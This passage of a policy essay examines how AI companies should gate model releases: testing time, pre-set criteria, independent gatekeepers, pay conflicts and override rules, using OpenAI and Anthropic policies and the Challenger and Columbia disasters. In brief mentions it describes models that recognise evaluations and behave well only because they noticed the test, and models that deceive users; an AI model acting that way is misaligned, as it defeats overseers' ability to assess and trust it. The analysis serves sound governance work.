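OpenAI's safety team had less than a week to test GPT-4o in 2024, and the company sent out launch party invitations before testing began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged that the launch was stressful for the team but insisted the company hadn't cut corners. The Decoder suggested that either OpenAI was reckless or its management thought fears about current models were exaggerated. The second is quite possible for a 2024 model, but managers who believe a model is safe before it is tested will probably see little harm in cutting the tests short.

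A short test can cost a lot of information without looking any different in the report. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000, and testers can run 500 sessions a week. In six weeks they run 3,000 sessions, and the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

In one week they run 500, and the chance falls to about 39 percent. Either way, a busy executive will probably be told "no dangerous behaviour found", even though the shorter test would probably miss this problem.

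Testers can also miss what a model can do by not trying hard enough to bring it out. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. A threshold score means little unless the criterion also sets the minimum number of runs and the techniques testers must use. If a test falls short of either, the company should record the result as missing rather than as a pass, because a weak test can produce a low score even for a capable model.

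### Listing the events that need approval

The cases suggest that a gate should depend on what happens to a model, whatever the company calls it. The main considerations are who will be able to use the model, what it will be able to do, and what safeguards will apply. A change to any of these can require approval.

| Event | When the company needs approval | Reason for a separate decision |
|---|---|---|
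| Continuing a major training run | At set points during the run | A model can cause harm before anyone deploys it |
| Internal deployment | Before staff or automated agents outside the development team use it | The model may reach the company's code and safety systems |
| Trial or preview, including a partner's | Before the first outside user gets access | Real users face the risk whatever the launch is called |
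| Wider access | Before the company drops vetting, a waiting list or a limit on countries | Safeguards that work for 50 known customers may fail with millions |
| New tools, fine-tuning or longer unsupervised work | Before any user can turn them on | Earlier tests didn't cover these abilities |
| Weaker safeguards | Before the change takes effect | The earlier approval assumed the stronger ones |
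| Released weights | Before publication, after tests on modified versions | The company can't take the model back |

Releasing a model's weights needs the strictest requirements because outsiders can then remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. The developer also can't observe incidents once the weights are public (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), so it may never learn that approving the release was a mistake.

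No list will cover every case, and people will disagree about whether a new feature counts as "longer unsupervised work". The gatekeeper should settle these disagreements, because the product team gains from a narrow reading. The company should treat an event as covered until the gatekeeper confirms in writing that it is exempt. Under that rule, OpenAI's staff could have ignored any second-hand message about what the lawyers thought. A partner such as Microsoft would need to accept the same rule in its contract.

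The drawback is a stream of trivial questions, which could make the gatekeeper slow and unpopular. A company can reduce the number of questions with a short list of standing exemptions, such as corrections to help-page text, and limit delays by promising to answer simple questions within two working days. Someone should also check a sample of the exempted events from time to time to see whether the list has begun to cover launches it shouldn't.

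### Fixing the criteria before the results arrive

Before the final tests begin, the company should write down which tests it will use, how much testing it requires, what score stops the release and how it will treat an unclear result. If it waits until people know the model's score, they can almost always find a respectable argument for setting the threshold just above it. The company should date the document and give the gatekeeper a copy.

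Sometimes a test turns out to be faulty. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with tasks it believed were a stronger assessment, although on one reading it had to update the policy first. The new tasks may well have been better. A company in this position can run both versions where practical and report both results, so the gatekeeper can see whether the replacement changed the outcome. If the old test is too broken to run, its result is missing and the gatekeeper has to approve the substitute.

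A stricter criterion can apply at once, but a looser one should apply only to models whose training starts after the change. A fixed delay of, say, 90 days would prevent last-minute edits, but executives who plan ahead could still loosen a criterion four months before a launch. If the rule had been based on when training starts, the footnote of May 2025 would not have applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would have had to meet the older wording, hold the model back or openly override its own standard.

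A delay also gives readers time to find mistakes. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers noticed that its threshold for AI research could mean either that AI doubles the overall rate of progress in capabilities or that it only doubles the productivity of researchers. Those are very different levels, and the company confirmed five weeks later that it meant the first. If a model had come close to the threshold in those weeks, Anthropic would have had to choose a reading while already knowing the result.

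The drawback is that a company may have to keep applying a criterion it now believes is wrong. If the old criterion would block a harmless model, an executive can still override it, but must give reasons and leave a record. This drawback is acceptable because otherwise the same executive could rewrite the criterion and leave no record of which model the change let through.

### When the tests are unfinished

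The rule has to state what happens if testers need more time when the launch date arrives. Either the model can't be released without approval, or permission comes automatically when time runs out. Without a stated default, the company will probably release on schedule, because customers and investors know about the launch date and few of them know about the tests.

OpenAI proposed the second default for government testing. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a launch. If it missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, developers could "deploy without penalty". OpenAI wanted an evaluation that didn't discourage companies from releasing models in frequent small steps.

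Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that such a rule is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded. Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45. If two companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 30 and would finish the second on day 60, but the second company can launch on day 45. With five models, four could launch before the team finished evaluating them. Companies tend to launch close together when competition is intense, so that is when models would be most likely to launch without a complete evaluation.

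Treating silence as approval once a deadline passes also rewards product teams for giving testers a model late. The product team usually controls when testers get the final version. If the launch date is fixed, a team that delivers three weeks late still launches on time and faces less testing. Requiring explicit approval means that late delivery delays the launch, which gives the team a reason to deliver earlier next time.

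Under that stricter default, a gatekeeper could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason, and a small, overworked safety team could delay an urgent security fix. Government gatekeeping also raises the worry that one office would control what companies may publish. Khan considers this concern legitimate but notes that OpenAI's design gives up the only hard stop. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

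Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission, which a company could adopt for its own gate. By the agreed date, the gatekeeper would have to approve the model, refuse it, or take a single extension of fixed length and list the remaining tests. The model would stay at its current stage during the extension. If the extension ended without a decision, the model would remain unapproved and the decision would pass to someone senior to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could also approve a smaller launch that the finished tests support, such as one limited to vetted customers, with the riskiest tools switched off.

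### Whether fixed criteria are too crude

Many researchers would object that the science of testing AI models is too young to set release thresholds in advance. A threshold set in January may be based on the wrong measurement by June, and a company that still follows it could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

The companies' own documents strongly support this objection. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes among its difficulties whether test results hold outside the test, and models that recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test could meet any fixed score.

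Rigid rules can also make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their methods. Meeting the deadline would have meant poorer tests, and Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months. But the example also shows that a firm rule need not do much harm, since the company missed the deadline and disclosed the delay and the reasons for it.

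Even when the science is too uncertain for a company to rely on a single score, it can decide in advance what evidence it needs, who will assess it and what happens if they can't agree. Anthropic did something like this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 and committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Its staff no longer had to settle whether a model had crossed a doubtful threshold before starting the work, because the report was required either way. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity had a similar effect.

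Gatekeepers can use their judgement freely to stop a release, but not to waive a failed test. If a model passes every test and an expert still thinks it is dangerous, the gatekeeper should be able to stop it on that ground alone. If it fails a test and an executive thinks the test is wrong, the executive may be right, but the criterion is still unmet and launching the model is an override. This arrangement will delay some harmless models, but that usually harms the public less than releasing a dangerous one because of a clever argument about its test score.

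## Choosing who can stop a release and keeping them independent

Firm criteria don't help much if the gatekeeper has too much to lose by applying them. Someone who would lose a job, a bonus or a testing budget by refusing a model has reasons to find it safe, and may not notice how those reasons affect their judgement. Companies often call such a person independent, a claim that can be tested by checking who appoints the gatekeeper, who pays them, what they own, what evidence they see and what targets they have to meet.

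### What to check

Anyone who can dismiss the gatekeeper at will can usually get a launch approved without arguing for it. The company should be able to produce a document stating who appoints the gatekeeper, for how long, and on what grounds they can be removed. Long terms help keep the gatekeeper independent. The director of Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, serves for at least eight years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms.

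The gatekeeper's budget matters as well as their salary. NASA's shuttle programme paid for much of its own safety oversight, and its budget determined how much safety work it could "buy". An AI gatekeeper needs staff and computing power to test a model. If the product team lends the computing power, it can weaken the tests simply by taking its machines back when it needs them.

Gatekeepers also need the raw test results. Foam insulation hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003, and engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage. The title of their slide suggested that the estimate was cautious, and they noted only at the bottom that the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model (later analysis put it at 400). The engineers had asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove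 the danger without the best evidence. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. A gatekeeper at an AI company should be able to read the transcripts behind a summary and order another test.

Sales and schedule targets can compromise a person's independence, and they are easy to find in written objectives and bonus formulas. A second job can compromise it too. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, one division chief handled shuttle safety for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

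Share ownership is the hardest of these to fix at an AI company, because nearly everyone there has some.

### The outsider on a plant's assessment team

IEC 61511 has a modest rule about independence. Before a plant's hazards are present, a team must assess whether the safety system works as intended. Clause 5.2.6.1.2 of the first edition (2003) requires this team to include "at least one senior competent person not involved in the project design team".

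That person can still work for the same company, report to the same plant manager, own shares in the business and be the only outsider among several designers. The rule is still useful because a senior person is more likely to contradict the designers, and a competent one can tell when the designers are wrong. The standard also entitles the team to all relevant information on request. It leaves pay, ownership and appointment to the company, although a note advises considering how independent the team is.

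The second edition of IEC 61511 requires further assessments while the plant is running, whereas previously only the one before start-up was mandatory (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*). An AI company could similarly have someone from outside the development team reassess a model after launch, when customers have found uses for it that nobody tested.

The process standard derives from a more general one, IEC 61508. As the safety consultant Lynskey (2026) points out, IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent when the risk is higher. An independent person may be enough for a low-risk function, but the highest safety integrity level requires an independent organisation. This approach seems sensible for AI too. A colleague from another team could assess a small update, but a model near a company's highest risk threshold needs an assessor whose employer doesn't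 profit from the model.

### The waivers before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's boosters. Since 1982, NASA had classed these seals as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a shuttle returned with a damaged secondary seal, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint.

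The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, both imposed a launch constraint and waived it for six flights in a row. It also found that the log tracking the problem recorded each decision, and that someone had written on its last page, "constraint can be lifted by project manager."

The launch director and the two most senior managers of the shuttle programme didn't know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness, although Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the problem with the seals. The waivers were therefore quiet overrides, even though they were logged.

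On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, recommended against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA staff challenged them. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, one of them asked the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company changed its recommendation. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at NASA's urging, against its own engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

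A stricter rule on waivers might not have prevented the accident, because the fatal leak was in a different kind of joint from the one that had prompted the constraint. But it would have given Mulloy's superiors six occasions to ask about the seals. Thiokol's reversal is a separate warning, because the company depended on NASA for business even though its engineers worked outside NASA and understood the seals better than almost anyone.

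### What NASA changed, and how it worked

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created the office within months, but didn't give it direct authority or its own money for safety work across the agency. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office pointed out the funding problem, but NASA didn't fix it.

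By 2003 the space shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36 percent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. NASA granted waivers when it couldn't redesign or replace a part, so many may have been reasonable at the time. But a manager who sees more than 3,000 accepted dangers probably won't be alarmed by one more.

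The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The shuttle programme could no longer grant its own waivers and would have to ask the authority for them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, told a hearing that he didn't want safety to rely on top managers stepping in once cost and schedule pressure had returned (SpaceNews).

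NASA appointed a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, to help set up the new authority (SpaceNews). At first the agency's head delegated the power to the chief engineer, who passed it on to named engineers. The programmes had no control over the position or funding of the engineers who oversaw them. NASA later divided the power among three authorities, for engineering, safety and health, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*.

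A task group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again felt that the agency had met the intent of the recommendations on management (SpaceRef). But seven of its members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time might give a misleading impression of accomplishment.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because of the risk that foam would damage it. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He argued that if that happened, the crew could shelter at the International Space Station. The two men recorded their objections and didn't appeal, and Discovery returned safely in July.

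One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he made the decision openly, knowing who disagreed and why. Nobody above Mulloy had been able to do that in 1986. After the reform, the top official could still override objections, but it was much harder to do so without anyone noticing.

Such arrangements need periodic checks. In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether its technical authorities were still meeting the Columbia board's intent (NASA 2018).

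### Four places to put the gatekeeper

**An executive officer** can act fastest, because someone who works with the developers every day can see a worrying result in the morning and stop a launch by the afternoon. A single named person also can't shift responsibility for the decision to a group. But the chief executive usually appoints this officer, sets their pay and can give them other duties, as NASA did with Mulloy. A company that chooses this option should have the board appoint the officer and set their pay, and should require the board's consent to remove them.

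**An internal committee** brings together more kinds of expertise, and it is harder to pressure five people than one. However, members may keep quiet once a senior manager has made up their mind. During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but were largely silent.

The voting rule matters more than it may seem. Suppose a committee has five members, each with a 60 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of objecting to a safe one. If the members judge independently, different rules give these results:

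| Votes needed to stop a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 1% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 8% |
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 41% |

A committee using the usual majority rule misses almost a third of the dangerous models. Letting any member stop a release catches nearly all of them, but also blocks two in five safe models. Requiring two votes to stop a release looks like a good compromise here. A committee whose members all fear the same chief executive would do worse under every rule, because their votes would not be independent.

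**A board committee** has authority over the chief executive, unlike an officer or an internal committee, and can protect a gatekeeper lower in the company. But directors work part-time, may know little about AI testing, and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. A committee that meets every quarter can't run a release gate by itself, so it is better suited to appointing the person who runs it and hearing disagreements.

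**An outside body** can have staff whose careers and savings don't depend on the company. The Columbia board admired the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force and sends a formal letter stating whether each is ready to launch. The rockets it checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The board credited the checks with reducing errors, but the checks may not explain the whole gap, since military and commercial launches differed in other ways.

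The main danger is commercial dependence, as with Thiokol. Anthropic has good rules against this for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation, nor the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in the organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff also disqualify a reviewer. Anthropic should avoid teams whose revenue depends entirely on it and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

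These reviewers can criticise a release but can't stop it. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed giving an independent safety body the power to stop shuttle launches. The body would hold one of "three keys" needed for a launch, and NASA and its contractor would hold the others. The Columbia board didn't think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations.

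An AI company could combine these placements by giving an executive officer the power to stop a release, having a board committee appoint and pay that officer, and having an outside body examine the evidence. Releasing the most dangerous models would also require the outside body's approval. This arrangement costs more than an advisory panel, but each part makes up for a weakness in another. The officer has time to follow the work, the committee can stand up to the chief executive, and the outside body owns no shares in the company.

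### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

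These terms are strong because a chief executive can rewrite a safety framework much more easily than a commitment to two attorneys general, and few companies tell their directors to ignore stockholders on any subject. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the foundation owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. A successful launch therefore gives the foundation more to spend on its charitable work, which could influence even a director with no personal financial interest.

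The committee's power also depends on what it learns, and OpenAI's framework doesn't require anyone to report a launch that goes against the advisory group's advice. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that had criticised OpenAI, thought the commitments could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, or could exist only on paper. It is hard to tell which without a known case of the committee refusing a release.

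According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), under Anthropic's stock market filing the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by a company they own. They lose this control once that company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

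| What to check | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The foundation's board chooses the members | Trustees choose their successors, under the plan Anthropic published in 2023 |
| Pay and budget | The 2025 commitments don't promise it a separate testing budget | The company's policy doesn't promise it one |
| Ownership | The foundation owns a large stake in the company | Trustees can't directly hold stock |
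| Evidence | The chair can observe the company's board | It receives Risk Reports with internal feedback, and can demand an external review |
| Commercial duties | Company directors must set aside stockholders' interests on safety | Directors it elects still have duties to stockholders |
| Power over a release | It can halt one | It usually has to act through the board |

Defenders of Anthropic's structure can point out that it protects the company from public shareholders who want faster releases. A fund that buys a large stake can't elect a board that would dismiss a cautious gatekeeper. The trustees also own no stock, which removes an obvious conflict of interest, although a ban on direct holdings may not cover every financial connection.

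Critics have doubted that the Trust would use its power, or could keep it. In 2024 the AI governance writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless, because a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms without the trustees' consent. Another concern is that the founders' special share protects the people with the most to gain from a release as well as the company's mission. The Trust is also slow, because trustees who object to a launch normally have to persuade or replace the directors, and by then customers may have been using the model for weeks.

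Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in 2024 that directors elected by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders. They don't have to put profit first, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But a director who wants to delay a profitable model is in a weaker legal position at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where the commitments exclude stockholders' finances from the decision.

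On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power over a particular release, and Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from one. A company could adopt both features.

### What a launch is worth to the safety lead

Suppose a company's safety lead earns $400,000 a year and owns $5 million of its shares. The lead expects a new model to raise the share price by 4 percent, which would be worth $200,000, or half a year's salary. If the model causes a disaster, the price will fall by 60 percent instead, and the lead will lose $3 million. With a probability *p* of disaster, the lead's expected gain from launching is

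(1 − *p*) × $200,000 − *p* × $3,000,000.

The lead's expected payoff from approving the model is positive whenever *p*, the chance of disaster, is below 6.25 percent. If the lead thinks the chance is 5 percent, approval is worth $40,000 to them on average. Most people outside the company, who don't share in the $200,000, would want a model with that risk kept off the market.

Even an honest lead who never does this calculation may lean towards release in a close decision. The lead loses much less if a refusal only postpones the launch, because most of the gain still arrives later. But delay becomes expensive if a rival launches first or staff have a chance to sell shares soon.

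**Fixed pay** removes the lead's financial reason to approve a release. The company pays the lead entirely in cash, with no bonus for launches or for the share price. A lead promoted from inside will already own shares, and should sell them or exchange them for a fixed sum before testing begins. This is expensive, and some good candidates will turn the job down. A lead with no stake also loses nothing by wrongly blocking a safe model, so they should have to give reasons for blocking a release. They may still want to please whoever decides their next raise, so a board committee should set their salary.

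**Deferred shares** can't be sold for several years. The delay stops the lead from selling soon after the launch, keeping the $200,000 and avoiding any later fall in the share price. The lead therefore loses money if the harm comes to light before the delay ends. The company can also cancel all the shares after a disaster, but this only lowers the break-even point from 6.25 percent to about 3.8 percent, because the lead can't lose more than $5 million, however much harm the model does to other people. Cancelling shares also gives the lead a strong reason not to report a problem discovered after launch.

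**Recusal** means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. It works well if one director out of seven has invested in a customer that is waiting for the model, but badly if everyone owns shares, since nobody would be left to decide. Recusal can also remove the person who understands the model best, although they can answer questions before leaving the room.

| Arrangement | Chance of disaster below which launching pays the lead |
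|---|---|
| Shares the lead can sell before harm appears | Any |
| Shares the lead has to keep | 6.25% |
| Deferred shares, all cancelled after a disaster | 3.8% |
| Fixed pay and no shares | None, because launching brings no financial gain |
| Recusal | Depends on what the remaining decision-makers own |

The best way to limit financial conflicts depends on the role. The person who can stop a release should have fixed pay and no shares, since only a few people hold such posts and a large AI company can afford it. Paying hundreds of testers this way would be much harder, so deferred shares are a reasonable compromise for them. Recusal suits boards, provided that enough directors without shares remain to make a decision.

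Anthropic's published policy sets stricter financial rules for external reviewers than for the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer, for whom it has no rule on shareholdings. The first two people to hold that post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. Fortune reported that the seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledge greatly reduces how much they personally gain from a launch, but the remaining 20 percent may still be worth a great deal. A founder may also approve a launch partly because it increases the amount they can give to causes they care about.

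### Whether outsiders know too little and arrive too late

An experienced developer might object that independent gatekeepers know much less about the model. The people who trained it know its odd habits and which tests tend to give misleading results. An outsider may spend a week learning how the system works when the launch is only two weeks away. A gatekeeper who has never built a model could block a harmless one because they misunderstood a chart, or approve a dangerous one because the developers explained it well.

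Anthropic's current policy has this timing problem. External reviewers may receive a Risk Report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it by then. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. The policy requires a full external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and has significant redactions. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and hopes to complete reviews before the board and the Trust see the report.

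But outside reviewers often come late because companies invite them late. The Aerospace Corporation starts work on a launch while engineers are still setting the design requirements, and continues until after the flight. At the time of the Columbia report, it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it didn't have to rely on the contractor's calculations. An AI company could similarly give outside reviewers access from the start of a training run and computing power to run their own tests, so they would have months to get to know the model before its release.

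But reviewers who spend months with a development team may come to share its assumptions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried about inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center becoming too "familiar" with the work they oversaw. A company could replace some of the reviewers for each new model, so that the review team always includes someone who knows the system and someone new to it.

Outsiders also don't need to know more than the developers to be useful. NASA's shuttle managers had concluded from 22 years of foam strikes that foam was a maintenance problem. A newcomer might have asked why anyone believed that, and found out how weak the evidence was. Developers have to explain why a model is safe in terms another expert can check, and if they can't, the gatekeeper has a good reason to wait.

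The objection is strongest for urgent decisions and for skills that few people have. If a model starts behaving dangerously overnight, an employee has to be able to stop it without waiting for an outside body to meet. And no AI evaluator yet has staff and experience comparable to the Aerospace Corporation's, so for now a company may have to fill some of these posts with its own experts. It can at least pay them in cash, give them their own computing budget and let only the board remove them.

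## Writing the rule for overrides

Even if a company chooses its criteria and gatekeeper well, its leaders will sometimes want to launch a model that the gatekeeper has refused. The company can forbid all overrides, or allow a few openly and under strict conditions.

### Forbidding overrides or allowing a few

A ban is simple, which helps when the people asking for an exception run the company. If the rule allows exceptions, they can argue before every difficult launch that this one qualifies. A ban also gives a product team that needs a safeguard a good reason to build it early. Anthropic's old pledge to pause if its protections fell short came close to a ban, but a footnote, which GovAI calls an "escape clause", let the company weaken its protections if competitors weren't meeting similar standards.

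The main argument against banning overrides is that a ban leads people to hide them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, describes how this can start. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he warns that people who find a safety requirement unreasonable may try to meet its letter and ignore its spirit.

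If the people who write the test report give in to that pressure, they override the gate by reporting a pass. The gatekeeper then approves the model because of that report, and nobody records a dispute, adds a substitute protection or sets an end date.

Karnofsky was defending a change he had promoted for about a year, and the pause he feared might have lasted for years. Most refusals delay one launch by weeks, so the pressure to misreport should be weaker. He also drew a different lesson, which was to drop the commitment rather than add a procedure for overriding it. Still, his account is direct evidence that a very burdensome rule puts pressure on the people who assess the risk.

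A ban on overrides would also block the few launches that ought to go ahead despite a failed test. The better rule therefore bans overrides only for releases the company can't reverse, and allows narrow, open overrides for the rest.

### How overrides weaken a gate

Suppose a gate misses 2 percent of the models it ought to stop. If leaders always respect its refusals, it cuts dangerous releases by a factor of 50. Now suppose leaders also overrule one in ten of its correct refusals. If *m* is the share of dangerous models that the gate misses and *o* is the share of correct refusals that leaders overrule, the share released is

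*m* + (1 − *m*) × *o* = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118.

So 11.8 percent of the dangerous models get out, and the factor falls to 8.5.

| Dangerous models the gate misses | Correct refusals overruled | Dangerous models released | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 2% | 50 |
| 2% | 10% | 11.8% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 14.5 |
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 34 |

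Better testing hardly helps here. Halving the misses to 1 percent could take a great deal of work and would raise the factor only to 9.2. Even perfect tests would raise it only to 10, while halving the overrides would raise it to 14.5.

The same calculation can also be used to judge a ban. If a ban led staff to misreport results, the gate would miss more dangerous models. Once it missed more than 11.8 percent of them, the ban would do worse than allowing open overrides one time in ten. That would take a lot of misreporting, so the argument against a ban is weaker if the company expects to override often. Directors can't measure either figure, but the comparison shows what they would have to believe to prefer one policy over the other.

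Overruling a mistaken refusal does no harm, because the model is safe. Suppose a gate stops 20 models over several years, ten of them dangerous, and leaders overrule five of the refusals. If all five models are harmless, the factor stays at 50. If the leaders choose no better than chance, an average of 2.5 dangerous models are released, and the factor falls below 4. So the rule has to keep overrides rare and also help leaders tell mistaken refusals from correct ones.

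### Grounds, signatures and reasons

The rule should list the only permitted grounds for an override. One good ground is that the test is faulty, with evidence such as a bug that a second team has reproduced. Another is that waiting would harm people outside the company, as when a new version closes a security hole. Other people can check both claims. The list should leave out launch dates, promises to investors and a general belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, because these could justify almost any release.

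The grounds for an override tend to widen over time. GovAI describes how this happened to Anthropic's escape clause, which the company reserved in 2023 for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The next version, from 2024, covered any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A company should therefore apply a new ground only to models whose training starts after the change, just as it should with looser criteria.

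The chief executive signs the request and is accountable for it. The chair of the board's safety committee, who should own no shares, decides whether to approve it. The person who runs the substitute protection signs only to confirm that it works. The gatekeeper writes the refusal that accompanies the form. The gatekeeper doesn't sign the form, because a signature would suggest agreement.

Nobody whose bonus depends on the launch may approve an override, and the chief executive may not delegate the decision. OpenAI allows delegation, which is reasonable for routine launches, but a chief executive could delegate an override decision to the executive who most wants the launch.

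The chief executive should write down the reasons for an override before the committee chair decides. The document should first state which criterion the model failed, because readers could miss the failure if the benefits came first. It should also state what evidence would show the decision was wrong.

Having to explain decisions may discourage some bad ones. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff often pointed out that the company would have to explain any change to its filters in the next update. Karnofsky thinks this discouraged, but did not rule out, changes that raised the risk. This is one insider's impression, but the decisions he describes, which include exempting particular customers from filters, are the same sort of decision as an override.

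### Substitute protection and an end date

A compensating measure has to address the specific failure. In 2024 Anthropic planned to vet partners who needed its standard safeguards adjusted, and called this a "compensating control". Vetting works well if the failed test shows that strangers could misuse the model, but it does little if the test shows that the model deceives its users, because an honest customer can't prevent the deception.

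Every override needs an expiry date, after which the company's systems automatically withdraw the model. Fourteen days is a reasonable maximum for a launch to selected customers. It gives staff time to fix many faults but is short enough that the people who approved the override will still remember why.

Without a time limit, a gap in safeguards can last for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Under a 14-day limit, somebody would have had to renew that exemption more than 20 times. But a limit helps only if somebody knows about the gap, so the company also has to check that its filters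 are running.

The rule should allow only one renewal, of at most 14 days, and only if the whole safety committee approves it using new test results. Without these limits, the company could keep a failed model in use all year by signing a new form every 14 days. A slightly changed model that fails the same criterion should count under the same override, or the product team could restart the time limit by changing the version number.

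Some events should end an override early, such as a confirmed case of serious misuse or a failure of the substitute protection. If a company lists the conditions that would invalidate its reasons, as OpenAI already does, it could have the override end automatically when software detects one of them.

Before launch, staff should also rehearse withdrawing the new model and returning to the previous one, and warn customers that this may happen. If the new version fixed a security hole, going back would reopen it, so the form has to specify another safe state, such as keeping the new version with its riskiest tools switched off.

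### Telling the board before launch

The whole board should receive the form at least 72 hours before launch, along with the refusal in the gatekeeper's own words. The gatekeeper or the company secretary should send both, so that the chief executive can't delay them or soften the wording. If two directors object, the launch waits until the board has met. For an urgent security fix, the notice period could shrink to a few hours, and the override could last only three days.

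Reporting is slower under Anthropic's current policy. The company tracks noteworthy departures from the protections described in a Risk Report and generally discloses them in the next report. It says it will try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it sets no maximum length for temporary changes. Reports come three to six months apart, so a departure could begin and end before directors read about it.

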